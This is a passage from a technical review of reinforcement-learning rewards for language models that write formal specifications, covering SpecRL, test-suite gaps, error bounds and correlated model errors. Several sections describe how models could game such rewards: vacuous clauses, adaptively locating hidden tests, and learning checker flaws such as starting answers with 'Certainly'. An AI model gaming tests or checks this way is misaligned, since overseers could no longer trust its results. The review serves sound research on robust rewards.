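$$r = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.50 \times \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{wrong outputs tested}}$$

An answer that fails a stage gets no reward for that stage or any later one. The full reward ranges from 0 to 1, and any verified specification scores at least 0.50 unless a separate rule sets its reward to zero.

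Their example has four wrong outputs for Max. Three are for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]: the sum 14, the arbitrary large number 100, and 3, which is in the array but is not its maximum. The fourth is 99 for an empty array, for which the program returns −1.

The weak specification of Max, with its non-empty precondition, rejects only 3, so its reward is 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625. A stronger specification drops the precondition and also requires the result to be an element of the array whenever the array is non-empty. It rejects 14 and 100 as well, so its reward is 0.875. Adding a clause that the result is −1 for an empty array makes the specification reject all four, which raises the reward to 1.0.

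Suppose GRPO samples these three together with an attempt that compiles but does not verify, which earns 0.20. The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.306. The table compares the resulting advantages with those the same group would get if the reward had no test stage.

| Attempt | Reward with tests | Advantage with tests | Reward without tests | Advantage without tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
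| Does not verify | 0.20 | −1.55 | 0.20 | −1.73 |
| Weak | 0.625 | −0.16 | 0.50 | +0.58 |
| Stronger | 0.875 | +0.65 | 0.50 | +0.58 |
| Full | 1.00 | +1.06 | 0.50 | +0.58 |

Without tests, the weak specification gets the same reward as the other two that verify, so the update makes all three more likely. With tests, its advantage becomes slightly negative, but only because the group contains better attempts. If the other three attempts had all failed to verify, the weak specification would get an advantage of +1.73 with or without tests. So the test stage can't steer the model away from a weak specification until the model samples a better one, which may rarely happen early in training.

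The staged reward gives the model some direction when no attempt verifies, since code that compiles scores higher than code that does not. In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) address the same shortage of successes in TLA+, a specification language for concurrent and distributed systems. They give the model a broken specification to repair and reward each level of improvement, with the largest reward for reaching the top level.

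The staged reward has the drawback of scoring the specification and the proof together. In Huang and colleagues' task, the model also has to write loop invariants, statements that stay true throughout a loop and help Dafny complete a proof. The attempt that failed to verify might contain the full specification and lack only an invariant. It would still get 0.20 and the lowest advantage in the group, while the weak specification gets 0.625. If a model could always verify the weak specification, it would have to verify the full one more than 53% of the time for the full one to get a higher average reward. The reward can therefore push a model that is poor at proofs toward easier specifications, even with the tests in place.

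### High scores without a faithful specification

Some specifications score well on at least one stage without describing the task. The table lists the reward that several of them would earn for Max from the four stages, before any special penalties, and a remedy for each.

| Specification of Max | Reward from the stages | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition "true" | 0.50 | wrong-output tests and a zero score for vacuous clauses |
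| Postcondition "false" | 0.20, or 0.70 without the verification stage | verification gate or right-output tests |
| Precondition "false" | 0.50 | separate scoring of the precondition and a zero score for vacuous clauses |
| Input must be [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]; result must be 5 | 0.875 | separate scoring of the precondition |
| No precondition; result is 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and −1 for an empty array | 1.00 | hidden tests on other inputs |

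Mutual agreement is even easier to reach without a correct specification. A specification and a checker that both always return true agree on every case, as do two that always return false. Paired positive and negative tests would rule out both pairs, but they require labels, the outside information that mutual agreement was supposed to avoid.

Wrong-output tests on their own have the opposite weakness, because the postcondition "false" rejects every wrong output. If Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage but kept the other weights, "false" would earn 0.70, the same as the full specification. The verification stage prevents this because Max always returns a result, and no result can satisfy "false".

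Vacuous specifications pass the gate easily, so Huang and colleagues give zero to any answer containing a vacuous clause such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. They also give zero to answers that change the program or use an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. The rule against vacuous clauses covers only particular clauses, so the postcondition $m = m$, which is just as empty as `true`, would still earn 0.50 unless the rule covered it too.

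Spencer and colleagues try to detect emptiness by altering the invariants in their specifications. Invariants are properties that must hold in every state a system can reach, and a tool called TLC checks them on small instances. The top reward level requires that an invariant hold and that a slightly altered version of it fail. For a counter that runs from 0 to $N$, the invariant that the count lies between 0 and $N$ holds. Changing the lower limit to 1 makes it fail, because the count can be 0, so the original invariant passes the check.

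This does not rule out always-true invariants, although Spencer and colleagues say it does so by construction. One of their alterations turns "=" into "≠", so the empty invariant "count = count" becomes "count ≠ count". That is false in every state, so TLC reports a failure and the empty invariant passes. The invariant "0 ≤ count" can also pass, although it doesn't check the upper limit. Checking that a property is sensitive to changes in its own text is weaker than checking that it rejects particular wrong behaviours.

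Preconditions need separate attention because narrowing one makes a specification both easier to verify and less informative. The specification in the table that covers only the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] earns the same reward as the stronger one, which covers every non-empty array. Misu and colleagues give each precondition two scores, the share of valid inputs it accepts and the share of invalid inputs it rejects. They score postconditions the same way, using right and wrong outputs. An overly narrow precondition therefore gets a low score for accepting valid inputs.

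One example is a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a specification that the verifier accepted, but its precondition excluded characters such as "+", and its postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter. The specification scored 0.36 on an existing single score based on how many faulty versions of the method fail verification. Removing the unnecessary precondition raised the score only to 0.39, and that gain came from a check the verifier could not complete. Separate scores for the precondition and postcondition would show that the first needs loosening and the second needs tightening.

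Misu and colleagues leave out cases that the verifier fails to decide. This is fair when measuring a finished specification, but a model in training could exploit it by writing clauses that the verifier can decide only on easy cases. The researchers do give a specification zero on all four scores if it has no postcondition or comes with altered code.

The last specification in the table is the most troublesome. Everything it requires is true of the program, so it can pass the verifier, and it has no precondition to penalise. It rejects all four wrong outputs but would accept 9 as the maximum of [2, 7]. A separately written checker could do the same by listing the tests and their answers. Only tests on other inputs would expose either one.

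Hiding the tests makes memorising them much harder. Huang and colleagues show the model only the program. Misu and colleagues split their tests so that an agent never sees the ones used for its final score. Agarwal and colleagues let the agent see three sample tests, all of which a correct specification must accept. A specification that accepted everything would pass those three but fail on the hidden invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

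Hidden tests can still share patterns that training rewards a model for exploiting. Huang and colleagues reuse the same tests throughout training. A model is unlikely to guess an exact input such as the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], but it could exploit a limit on array length. If no test contained an array longer than ten elements, a specification that covered only arrays of up to ten elements would lose no reward.

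## What finite agreement can establish in theory

Passing every test limits how often a specification is likely to be wrong, but only if the tests were drawn at random from the cases that matter and were not used to choose the specification. Training usually breaks both conditions.

### One specification and random tests

Suppose a specification gives the wrong verdict on a share $e$ of cases. It passes one random test with probability $1-e$, and it passes $n$ independent tests with probability

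$$(1-e)^n$$

A specification that is wrong on 10% of cases therefore has a 28% chance of passing 12 tests. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for $e$ gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ for large $n$. A specification with a higher error rate has less than a 5% chance of passing all $n$ tests.

Passing 12 tests cannot rule out an error rate of about 22%, and passing 78 cannot rule out one of about 3.8%. Twelve is close to the average number of wrong outputs per program in Huang and colleagues' work, and 78 is close to the average number of correct outputs per problem in Agarwal and colleagues' work. Even if these tests were random, each limit would cover only one kind of error. A specification that accepts every output would still pass all 78 tests, because they use only correct outputs.

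The upper limit on the error rate also shrinks slowly as more tests pass. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion passed tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

In practice, people and models choose the tests, which can make a suite much better or much worse than the formula implies. Suppose users' arrays have between 0 and 99 elements, with every length equally likely. A specification of Max that is wrong only for the empty array has an error of 1%, and 12 random tests would miss it 89% of the time. A test author who thinks of the empty array catches the error with one test. But if that author never tests an array longer than 20 elements, a specification that accepts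 any result for longer arrays will pass however many tests the author adds, even though it is wrong on 79% of users' arrays.

Tests aimed at likely weaknesses, such as those from Codeforces hacks, are probably better than random tests at catching the mistakes people anticipate. But a perfect score on them doesn't establish an error rate. A trainer could sample inputs in proportion to how often users supply them, but wrong outputs have no natural frequency, so it is hard even to define an error rate for them.

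### Many specifications and one set of tests

Trying many specifications gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck. Suppose somebody fixes $N$ candidates before drawing the tests. Any particular candidate with an error above $e$ passes with probability at most $(1-e)^n$, which is at most $\exp(-en)$. The chance that at least one such candidate passes is therefore at most $N\exp(-en)$. To keep this below $d$, it is enough to have

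$$n \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/d)}{e}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, one candidate needs about 300 tests and 100,000 candidates need about 1,451. Selecting from 100,000 candidates therefore takes less than five times as many tests as checking one.

The number of specifications tried still matters when there are few tests. Huang and colleagues sample 160 specifications per program over a training run. If those 160 had been fixed in advance and the 12 tests were random, the 95% limit on the error of any that passed would be about 49%, up from 22% for a single specification.

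But the 160 candidates are not fixed in advance. Each update depends on earlier scores, so later candidates are partly a response to the tests. As an extreme example, suppose a program has a million possible inputs, numbered in order, and the suite contains one wrong output for each of 12 hidden inputs. A learner submits a specification that is accurate except that it accepts any output for inputs up to number 500,000. From the score, it learns how many of the hidden inputs are in that half. By repeatedly halving the range, it can locate each hidden input in at most 20 attempts, or all 12 in at most 240. It can then submit a specification that is accurate on those 12 inputs and accepts any output on the other 999,988. This specification gets full marks, and it would also pass the verifier, because it never rejects the program's output.

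The formula can be extended to cover this kind of learning, but the result isn't very useful. Twelve tests allow 13 possible scores, so a learner that reacts to every score could submit any of up to $13^{159}$ specifications on its 160th attempt. Counting all of these as candidates raises the requirement for 1% error to about 41,000 tests. This is a worst case, and a language model probably learns far less from each score. The actual requirement lies between the two calculated values and depends on the learner.

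Fresh tests avoid the selection problem for a finished specification. If a trainer draws 300 random tests after training and the specification passes them all, the simple 1% limit applies again, regardless of how the model found the specification. Using those tests to choose among checkpoints would reintroduce the problem.

### Agreement and correctness

All of this assumes that the labels are right. If a specification is compared with a separately written checker, the same formulas limit only how often the two disagree. Let $e_S$ and $e_K$ be the error rates of the specification and the checker, and let $D$ be their rate of disagreement. Then

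$$|e_S - e_K| \le D$$

If a checker is wrong on 1% of cases and the specification disagrees with it on 1%, the specification is wrong on at most 2%. If the checker's error rate is unknown, low disagreement shows only that the two are about equally accurate, and both could be wrong on most cases.

Suppose each is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases and are both wrong on 1%. If their errors coincide, they never disagree and are still wrong on 10%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the range in between. For error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with correlation $\rho$, the rate of shared error is

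$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both error rates are 10%, a correlation of 0.25 between the errors raises the chance of a shared error from 1% to 3.25% and lowers the chance of disagreement from 18% to 13.5%. The pair disagrees less, and so looks more trustworthy, because its errors coincide more often.

Decades ago, some engineers proposed using this kind of agreement to test safety-critical software. They would write two programs from the same requirements and treat an output as correct whenever both produced it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption behind this method, that separately written programs fail independently.

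Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to evaluate 15 conditions on simulated radar data, such as whether a set of points fits inside a given circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

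The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97% of cases, within the 1.5% limit that 200 passed tests imply. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two cases.

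About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to gaps in the students' geometry, since an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the requirements. They limit their conclusion to this one application and do not claim that multiple versions are useless.

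In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs computed the circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

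Majority voting among three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs can outvote it. The groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting seems to have removed the unusual mistakes but had little effect on the common one.

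Language models also share errors on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. High confidence may not help identify shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models were often confident in wrong answers shared across providers, though this result comes from only 46 questions.

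Using a checker from a different family of models may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims, and also trained simple classifiers to read a judgement from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose slightly. The accuracy of each judge mattered more than the difference in family.

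Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without labels. They give two models a claim and its opposite, and if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The same idea could work for specifications when each input has only one right output. If a specification and its checker both accept 5 and 100 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], both must be too weak. But if both had misread "maximum" as "minimum", they would accept 1 and reject everything else, and the check would find no contradiction.

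### One case and every case

No program can decide for every pair of specifications whether they are equivalent, even if a computer can evaluate both on any single case. Testing therefore can't be replaced by a general equivalence checker.

To see why, take any computer program $M$ that needs no input, and consider two specifications for an input $x$ (a natural number) and an output $y$:

- $A$ requires that $y = 0$.
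- $B$ requires that $y = 0$ and that $M$ has not stopped within $x$ steps.

Checking $A$ or $B$ on a particular input $x$ is easy, because a computer can run $M$ for $x$ steps and see whether it stops. But $A$ and $B$ are equivalent exactly when $M$ never stops. A general procedure for deciding equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists. Agreement on the first million inputs shows only that $M$ runs for at least a million steps.

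If a computer can evaluate two specifications on any case, trying every case in order will eventually find a difference if there is one, but the search will never end if they are equivalent. Limiting the inputs to a finite set makes equivalence decidable in principle, but an array of ten 32-bit integers already has about $2 \times 10^{96}$ possible values. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every pair of specifications, but many particular pairs can still be proved equivalent.

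### Wrong rewards as noise

Since some wrong specifications will earn rewards, it matters how much this harms training. A false acceptance gives a reward to a wrong attempt, and a false rejection withholds one from a right attempt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse both under GRPO for rewards of 0 or 1. Let TPR be the probability that a right attempt earns the reward and FPR the probability that a wrong one does. Their result depends on the difference

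$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

On average, the advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is the probability that the model produces a wrong attempt and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then in a simplified model of training, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If $J$ is positive, wrong attempts become rarer and eventually disappear. If it is zero, their share doesn't change systematically, and if it is negative, they take over. So a checker that rewards 95% of right attempts and 70% of wrong ones should still lead to a good model, but more slowly. Progress is also very slow when $p$ is close to 1, because the model almost never produces a right attempt to reinforce. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards for Python programming tasks, training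 switched from improving the model to making it worse at about $J = 0$, as predicted.

Other experiments fit less well. *Checking the Checkers* describes one in which flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy only from about 76% to 72%. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4. The review also notes that false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same $J$.

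For specifications, the bigger problem is the assumption that errors are random. A fixed test suite gives the same specification the same verdict every time. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a task, one is faithful, four are the same weak specification that no test catches, and the other 95 fail. Four of the five attempts that pass are then wrong, even though the suite accepts only about 4% of wrong attempts and $J$ is high, at about 0.96. Sampling more attempts doesn't change that proportion. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) treats this kind of limit more generally, in terms of the generator's coverage and the checker's error profile.

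Training could make the proportion worse. Rad and colleagues find that when several answers are correct, the one that was most common at the start eventually dominates. A weak specification that always passes earns the same reward as a correct answer, so their model would predict that it displaces the faithful specification, because the weak one starts out four times as common.

### Errors that a model can repeat

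Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied the effect of repeatable checking errors using arithmetic problems, where they could always compute the right answer. They added flaws to an accurate checker and trained two models with each flawed version. False rejections mostly delayed learning. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only slowed learning, because the models learned to get around the language check and then improved at arithmetic.

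False acceptances were more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to start with that word while still doing mostly correct arithmetic, and their accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

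Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model initially produces the rewarded pattern and whether attempts containing it tend to be better or worse than average. A common pattern leads to collapse if it goes with worse answers and to a plateau if it goes with better ones. A rare pattern that goes with worse answers tends to disappear. By this reasoning, rewarding a specification of Max that omits one clause would probably cause a plateau, since the rest is useful, while rewarding an empty specification could cause a collapse. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on specifications.

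The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted nearby answers on both sides of the right one against a version that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made strictly fewer mistakes but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Errors in ordinary test suites may be less dangerous than these artificial ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on the same Python tasks with either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and close to half of the false acceptances in the main experiment were for code that was actually wrong. Yet after 400 steps, the two groups differed by only 0.20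 points on held-out tasks. False acceptances were common from the beginning and did not increase. Zhang interprets this to mean that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about more capable models.

*Checking the Checkers* also cites more general results on proxy rewards that give reasons for caution. A model can exploit a proxy that is not equivalent to the true goal, and training eventually over-optimises a learned proxy, according to these results. A simple calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose a specification's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. If a trainer selects specifications for high scores, quality rises on average by only half as much as the score. If instead a few poor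 specifications have very large errors in their favour, they can dominate the highest scores, and stronger selection then lowers the quality of the specifications selected.

These results do not predict how a particular model will search. The bounds for reused tests allow for a learner that learns as much as possible from each score, while the noise model assumes that errors do not depend on what the model writes. Real training falls between these cases, and *Checking the Checkers* identifies the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as the largest gap in the field. For example, a suite with no long arrays can do harm only if the model sometimes writes specifications that ignore long arrays. How often it does so depends on its earlier training, and whether such specifications become more common depends on what else earns a reward.

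## Training experiments with test-based rewards

The most direct experiment with a test-based reward is SpecRL, which Huang and colleagues published in April 2026. They trained small language models to restore the specifications of Dafny programs and rewarded each verified attempt based on the share of wrong outputs it rejected. Their largest model's specifications rejected more wrong outputs and passed the verifier more often than those from the same model trained with a different reward, but both rates remained low.

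### The SpecRL experiment

Huang and colleagues take a verified Dafny program and remove its specification and its proof annotations, such as loop invariants. The model must then write both without changing the code.

Huang and colleagues used 4,389 Py2Dfy programs for training and 274 for choosing among saved versions of the model, with 54,284 negative tests in all. Their main evaluation uses 232 DafnyComp programs that were not used in either step. These are much harder, averaging 227 lines and 5.7 methods, compared with 61 and 2.2 in the training set. A smaller evaluation uses 107 of the longest programs in DafnyBench.

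The four models are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. An earlier project, Re:Form, had already trained them on Dafny with supervised fine-tuning, and it also inspired the reference-based reward that SpecRL is compared with. The two rewards differ only in the last stage. In that stage, SpecRL scores the negative tests, while the reference-based reward is full if Dafny can prove that the model's specification implies the one in the dataset, and zero otherwise.

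The table gives average results for single attempts by the 7B model.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reference-based reward | SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyComp: compiles | 67.03% | 78.02% | 78.50% |
| DafnyComp: passes the verifier | about 5.4% | about 7.8% | 10.40% |
| DafnyComp: negative tests rejected | 18.15% | 17.58% | 24.30% |
| DafnyComp: provably implies the reference | 2.93% | 3.02% | 5.87% |
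| DafnyBench: passes the verifier | 22.43% | 24.77% | 26.40% |
| DafnyBench: negative tests rejected | 13.75% | 14.67% | 16.54% |

These gains are smaller than the relative figures suggest. The abstract reports that the 7B model improved by 49.96% in verification and 26.46% in rejection over its starting point, with eight attempts per program. In absolute terms, the number of DafnyComp programs with at least one verified answer rose from 26 to 39 out of 232, compared with 33 for the reference-based reward. The rejection rate rose from 21.35% to 27.00%. The smallest model's single-attempt verification rate tripled, but only from 1.19% to 3.61%.

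The direction of the results is consistent, though. On DafnyComp, SpecRL had the highest single-attempt rejection rate at every model size, and its gain over the starting point grew from 2.3 percentage points at 0.5B to 6.2 at 7B. This consistency is useful because Huang and colleagues report one figure for each setup and no spread across repeated training runs.

The reward for stronger specifications also raised the verification rate, even though a stronger postcondition is harder to prove. Huang and colleagues point out that Dafny relies on a method's specification when it checks the method's callers, so strengthening one specification can allow the whole program to verify. Consistent with this, the relative gain in verification was 91% on DafnyComp and only 18% on the DafnyBench programs, which average 3.0 methods each. But the two sets also differ in other ways, so this is weak support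 for the explanation.

The experiments also compared the 7B model with much larger general-purpose ones. GPT-5.1, the strongest of these, rejected 19.60% of the DafnyComp tests, fewer than the 7B model's 24.30%. GPT-5.1's output passed verification slightly more often with one attempt (11.10%) and clearly more often with eight (22.84% of programs, compared with 16.81%). The comparison of rejection rates favours SpecRL because the 7B model was trained on this exact task with tests of the same kind.

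The experiment was cheap by the standards of language-model training. The tests cost about $250, and training the four models took about 3,160 GPU-hours on RTX 4090 cards, including about 1,680 for the 7B model. Running the tests took up roughly 13% of each training step, and verification took up roughly 26%. For a trainer who already runs a verifier, the tests are a moderate extra expense.

### Removing the tests or the verifier

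Huang and colleagues retrained the 1.5B model with one part of the reward missing to see what each part contributed. The table again shows results for single attempts on DafnyComp.

| Version of the 1.5B model | Passes the verifier | Negative tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full SpecRL reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| No test stage | below 4.42% | 19.11% |
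| No verification stage | below 1.72% | 29.42% |

Without the tests in the reward, the model still improved a little on rejection, presumably because more of its answers compiled. The tests account for about 3.1 points of the full reward's gain of 4.4 percentage points.

Removing the verification stage gave the highest rejection rate, but the verification rate fell below its level before reinforcement learning. One explanation is that the model learned to write specifications that are too strong, with the postcondition "false" as the extreme case. A more benign explanation is that the model may have written true specifications without the loop invariants needed to prove them, since it earned no reward for invariants without the verification stage. The rejection and verification rates cannot distinguish these explanations. Positive tests could, because a specification that is too strong would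 reject some of the program's actual outputs, while a true but unproved one would accept them all.

The same problem arises when trainers reward a model for writing ordinary tests that catch bugs, because a test that always fails will flag every faulty program. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a reward for detecting faulty versions of a program, with a penalty for any test that fails on a correct repair. The penalty serves the same purpose as SpecRL's verification stage, but it relies on a concrete case instead of a proof.

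### How a yes-or-no reward stops teaching

Huang and colleagues use a method called findItem to illustrate the difference between the two rewards. The method takes a list of items, some of which may be missing, and returns true if one of the items has a given name. Each of the eight negative tests pairs an input with the wrong output. Two give true when no item matches, and six give false when an item does match. The match is in the first position in three of those six and further along in the other three.

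The table shows three specifications for this method, with the reward each would earn if it passed the verifier.

| What the specification requires | Tests rejected | SpecRL reward | Reference-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the result is true, some item matches (the dataset's reference) | 2/8 | 0.625 | full |
| The same, and if the first item matches, the result is true (from the reference-based model) | 5/8 | 0.8125 | full |
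| The result is true exactly when some item matches (from SpecRL) | 8/8 | 1.00 | full |

The dataset's reference specification is too weak, since a method that always returns false would satisfy it. The model trained with the reference-based reward added a condition about the first item. This made its specification provably stronger than the reference, which was already enough for the full reward.

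Suppose a GRPO group contains one attempt of each kind. The reference-based reward gives all three the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under SpecRL, the advantages are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the update favours the full specification over the other two.

This problem is largely due to the reference, however. If the dataset had contained the full specification, the implication check would have given neither weaker one any credit. SpecRL therefore differs from the reference-based method in two ways. It replaces the reference with tests and gives partial credit, and the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

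There is separate evidence that partial credit alone can matter a lot. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35B model to write Dafny code and its proof for a fixed specification. They compared a yes-or-no reward for verification with one based mainly on the share of proof obligations (the separate claims a verifier must establish) that an attempt satisfied. With the other settings matched, the model produced verified solutions for 93.5% of held-out programs when trained with the graded reward and 71.0% when trained with the yes-or-no reward. When the model only had to supply the proof, the rates were much closer, at 76.7% and 75.2%.

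In both cases, the yes-or-no reward gave GRPO no information because every attempt in a group got the same score. Ma and colleagues describe groups in which every attempt fails, whereas in findItem every attempt can succeed. It is quite possible, then, that some of SpecRL's lead comes from grading and would also appear with a graded reference-based reward, such as one that gave credit for each reference clause a specification implied. Huang and colleagues do not report testing such a reward, nor a version of SpecRL that gives test credit only for rejecting every test, which would be another useful control.

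The eight findItem tests also have a gap, because any match in them falls within the first three positions. A specification that kept the original clause and required "true" only for a match among the first three items would reject all eight wrong answers and earn the full reward. It would still accept "false" when only the fourth item matches.

### Measures that do not depend on the tests

The rejection rate is SpecRL's main result, but it is also the measure closest to what the model was trained on. The DafnyComp programs are new to the model, but the same procedure generated their tests and the training tests, using the same language models to produce the wrong outputs. If that procedure produces some kinds of mistake more often than others, a model could learn to exclude those kinds and score well on new programs without improving as much on other kinds of mistake.

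Another weakness is that the measure appears to include answers that failed verification. The 7B model's answers rejected 24.30% of tests on average, but only 10.40% of them passed verification. Even if every verified answer rejected every test, at least 13.9 of the 24.3 percentage points would come from unverified ones. Some of those specifications may be true but unproved, while others may reject correct outputs too. Counting rejections only from verified specifications would be more informative and match the reward more closely.

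Verification doesn't depend on the tests. A model could raise the verification rate by writing weaker specifications, but the rejection rate also rose here, so a general weakening is unlikely to explain the increase.

The strongest evidence is probably Spec-Superiority, the share of specifications that provably imply the dataset's reference. This measure involves no tests, and the rival reward trains for it directly. SpecRL still scored higher at all four model sizes, reaching 5.87% on single attempts with the 7B model, against 3.02% for the rival reward. This suggests that the models learned something about writing stronger specifications, not just patterns specific to one test generator.

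This evidence rests on small numbers. With eight attempts per program, the 7B model wrote a specification that implied the reference for 21 of the 232 programs, compared with 18 under the rival reward and 15 before reinforcement learning. Faults in the references also make the measure less reliable. For findItem, a specification could imply the reference and still allow a method to miss every match. Implication alone also doesn't rule out specifications that are too strong, since "false" implies everything.

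It is unclear how far the results would carry over to stronger models. Small models struggle to write proofs even with help. Ma and colleagues trained an 8B model that completed the proof for 53.2% of held-out DafnyBench programs when given the correct specification, up to 20 turns and live feedback from the verifier. SpecRL's models had to write the specification as well, in a single attempt. Many of their failures may therefore reflect weak proofs, and a model whose output rarely verifies will rarely reach the test stage of the reward. A stronger prover would get more use out of the tests, but it might also be better at finding their gaps.

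The experiment also doesn't measure whether a specification matches the user's intention, because it treats the behavior of the deterministic programs as correct. A specification that accurately describes a bug in a program would score well on every measure in the table, except perhaps Spec-Superiority if the reference excludes the bug.

### Tests as a guide to repair

VeriSpecGen starts from an informal description, so it comes closer to the user's intention. Ye, Yang and colleagues built it to write specifications in Lean, repair them using tests, and turn the repair records into data for supervised fine-tuning. They use the tests to choose which specifications need repair and which runs are good enough to train on, but the training objective doesn't include test scores.

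The system keeps a map from each test to the requirement it checks. Suppose the task is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties, and the specification wrongly accepts 2 as the answer for [1, 2]. The system uses the map to trace the failure to the rule for ties, then gives the model that requirement and the failing test as the basis for a local repair.

This tracing was important on VERINA, the Lean benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote acceptable specifications for 59.0% of tasks directly, 73.8% with repair based on plain test failures, and 86.6% with the full system. For the weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B, repair based on plain test failures lowered the score from 29.3% to 20.9%, while the full system raised it to 50.3%. A test-based reward doesn't identify the faulty clause either, but reinforcement learning compares several attempts and doesn't ask the model to interpret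 a failure, so it won't necessarily cause the same harm.

To create training data, Ye, Yang and colleagues ran the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 11,981 programming problems, and it produced successful specifications for 6,842 of them. They split the records of those runs into 343,827 examples of 11 subtasks, such as listing requirements, writing tests and repairing a clause. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on different selections of these examples. The table gives first-attempt scores on VERINA's specification tasks.

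| Training data | Examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.7% | 29.4% |
| Final specifications only | 6,842 | 9.5% | 30.4% |
| All subtasks | 343,827 | 22.8% | 43.5% |
| All except writing tests and matching them to requirements | 121,531 | 30.3% | 47.6% |

These gains are larger than SpecRL's, and the measure is more independent, because the system never used VERINA's tests to produce the data. It is less clear that the test verdicts caused the gains. The small models were imitating a much stronger one, and they were not compared with models trained on records that had not passed the tests. Training only on final specifications that had passed helped little, and it made the 4B model worse. The researchers conclude that the models learn from the intermediate steps. That could be right, but the best-performing selection of data also had about 18 times as many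 examples.

Training the best 4B model for specifications lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 60.0% to 40.0%. Averaging its parameters with those of the original model, weighted mostly toward the original, prevented this drop but removed nearly all of the improvement in specifications.

### Tests as a filter

SpecCoder uses tests more strictly, to decide which individual examples enter the training data. Le-Anh and colleagues have a teacher model insert assertions at several points in a working program, run them, and revise them based on the results. They accept the annotated program only if each assertion holds every time a correct run reaches it and rejects at least 90% of the faulty versions that could affect it. Because the assertions are already executable code, they don't need to be translated from declarative statements or proved.

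They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5-Coder models on the accepted programs and evaluated them on 150 Codeforces problems. The table shows the models' results for final postconditions, which are closer to specifications in the usual sense than the assertions inside the code. Correctness measures how often a postcondition holds on correct runs, and rejection measures how many faulty versions it catches.

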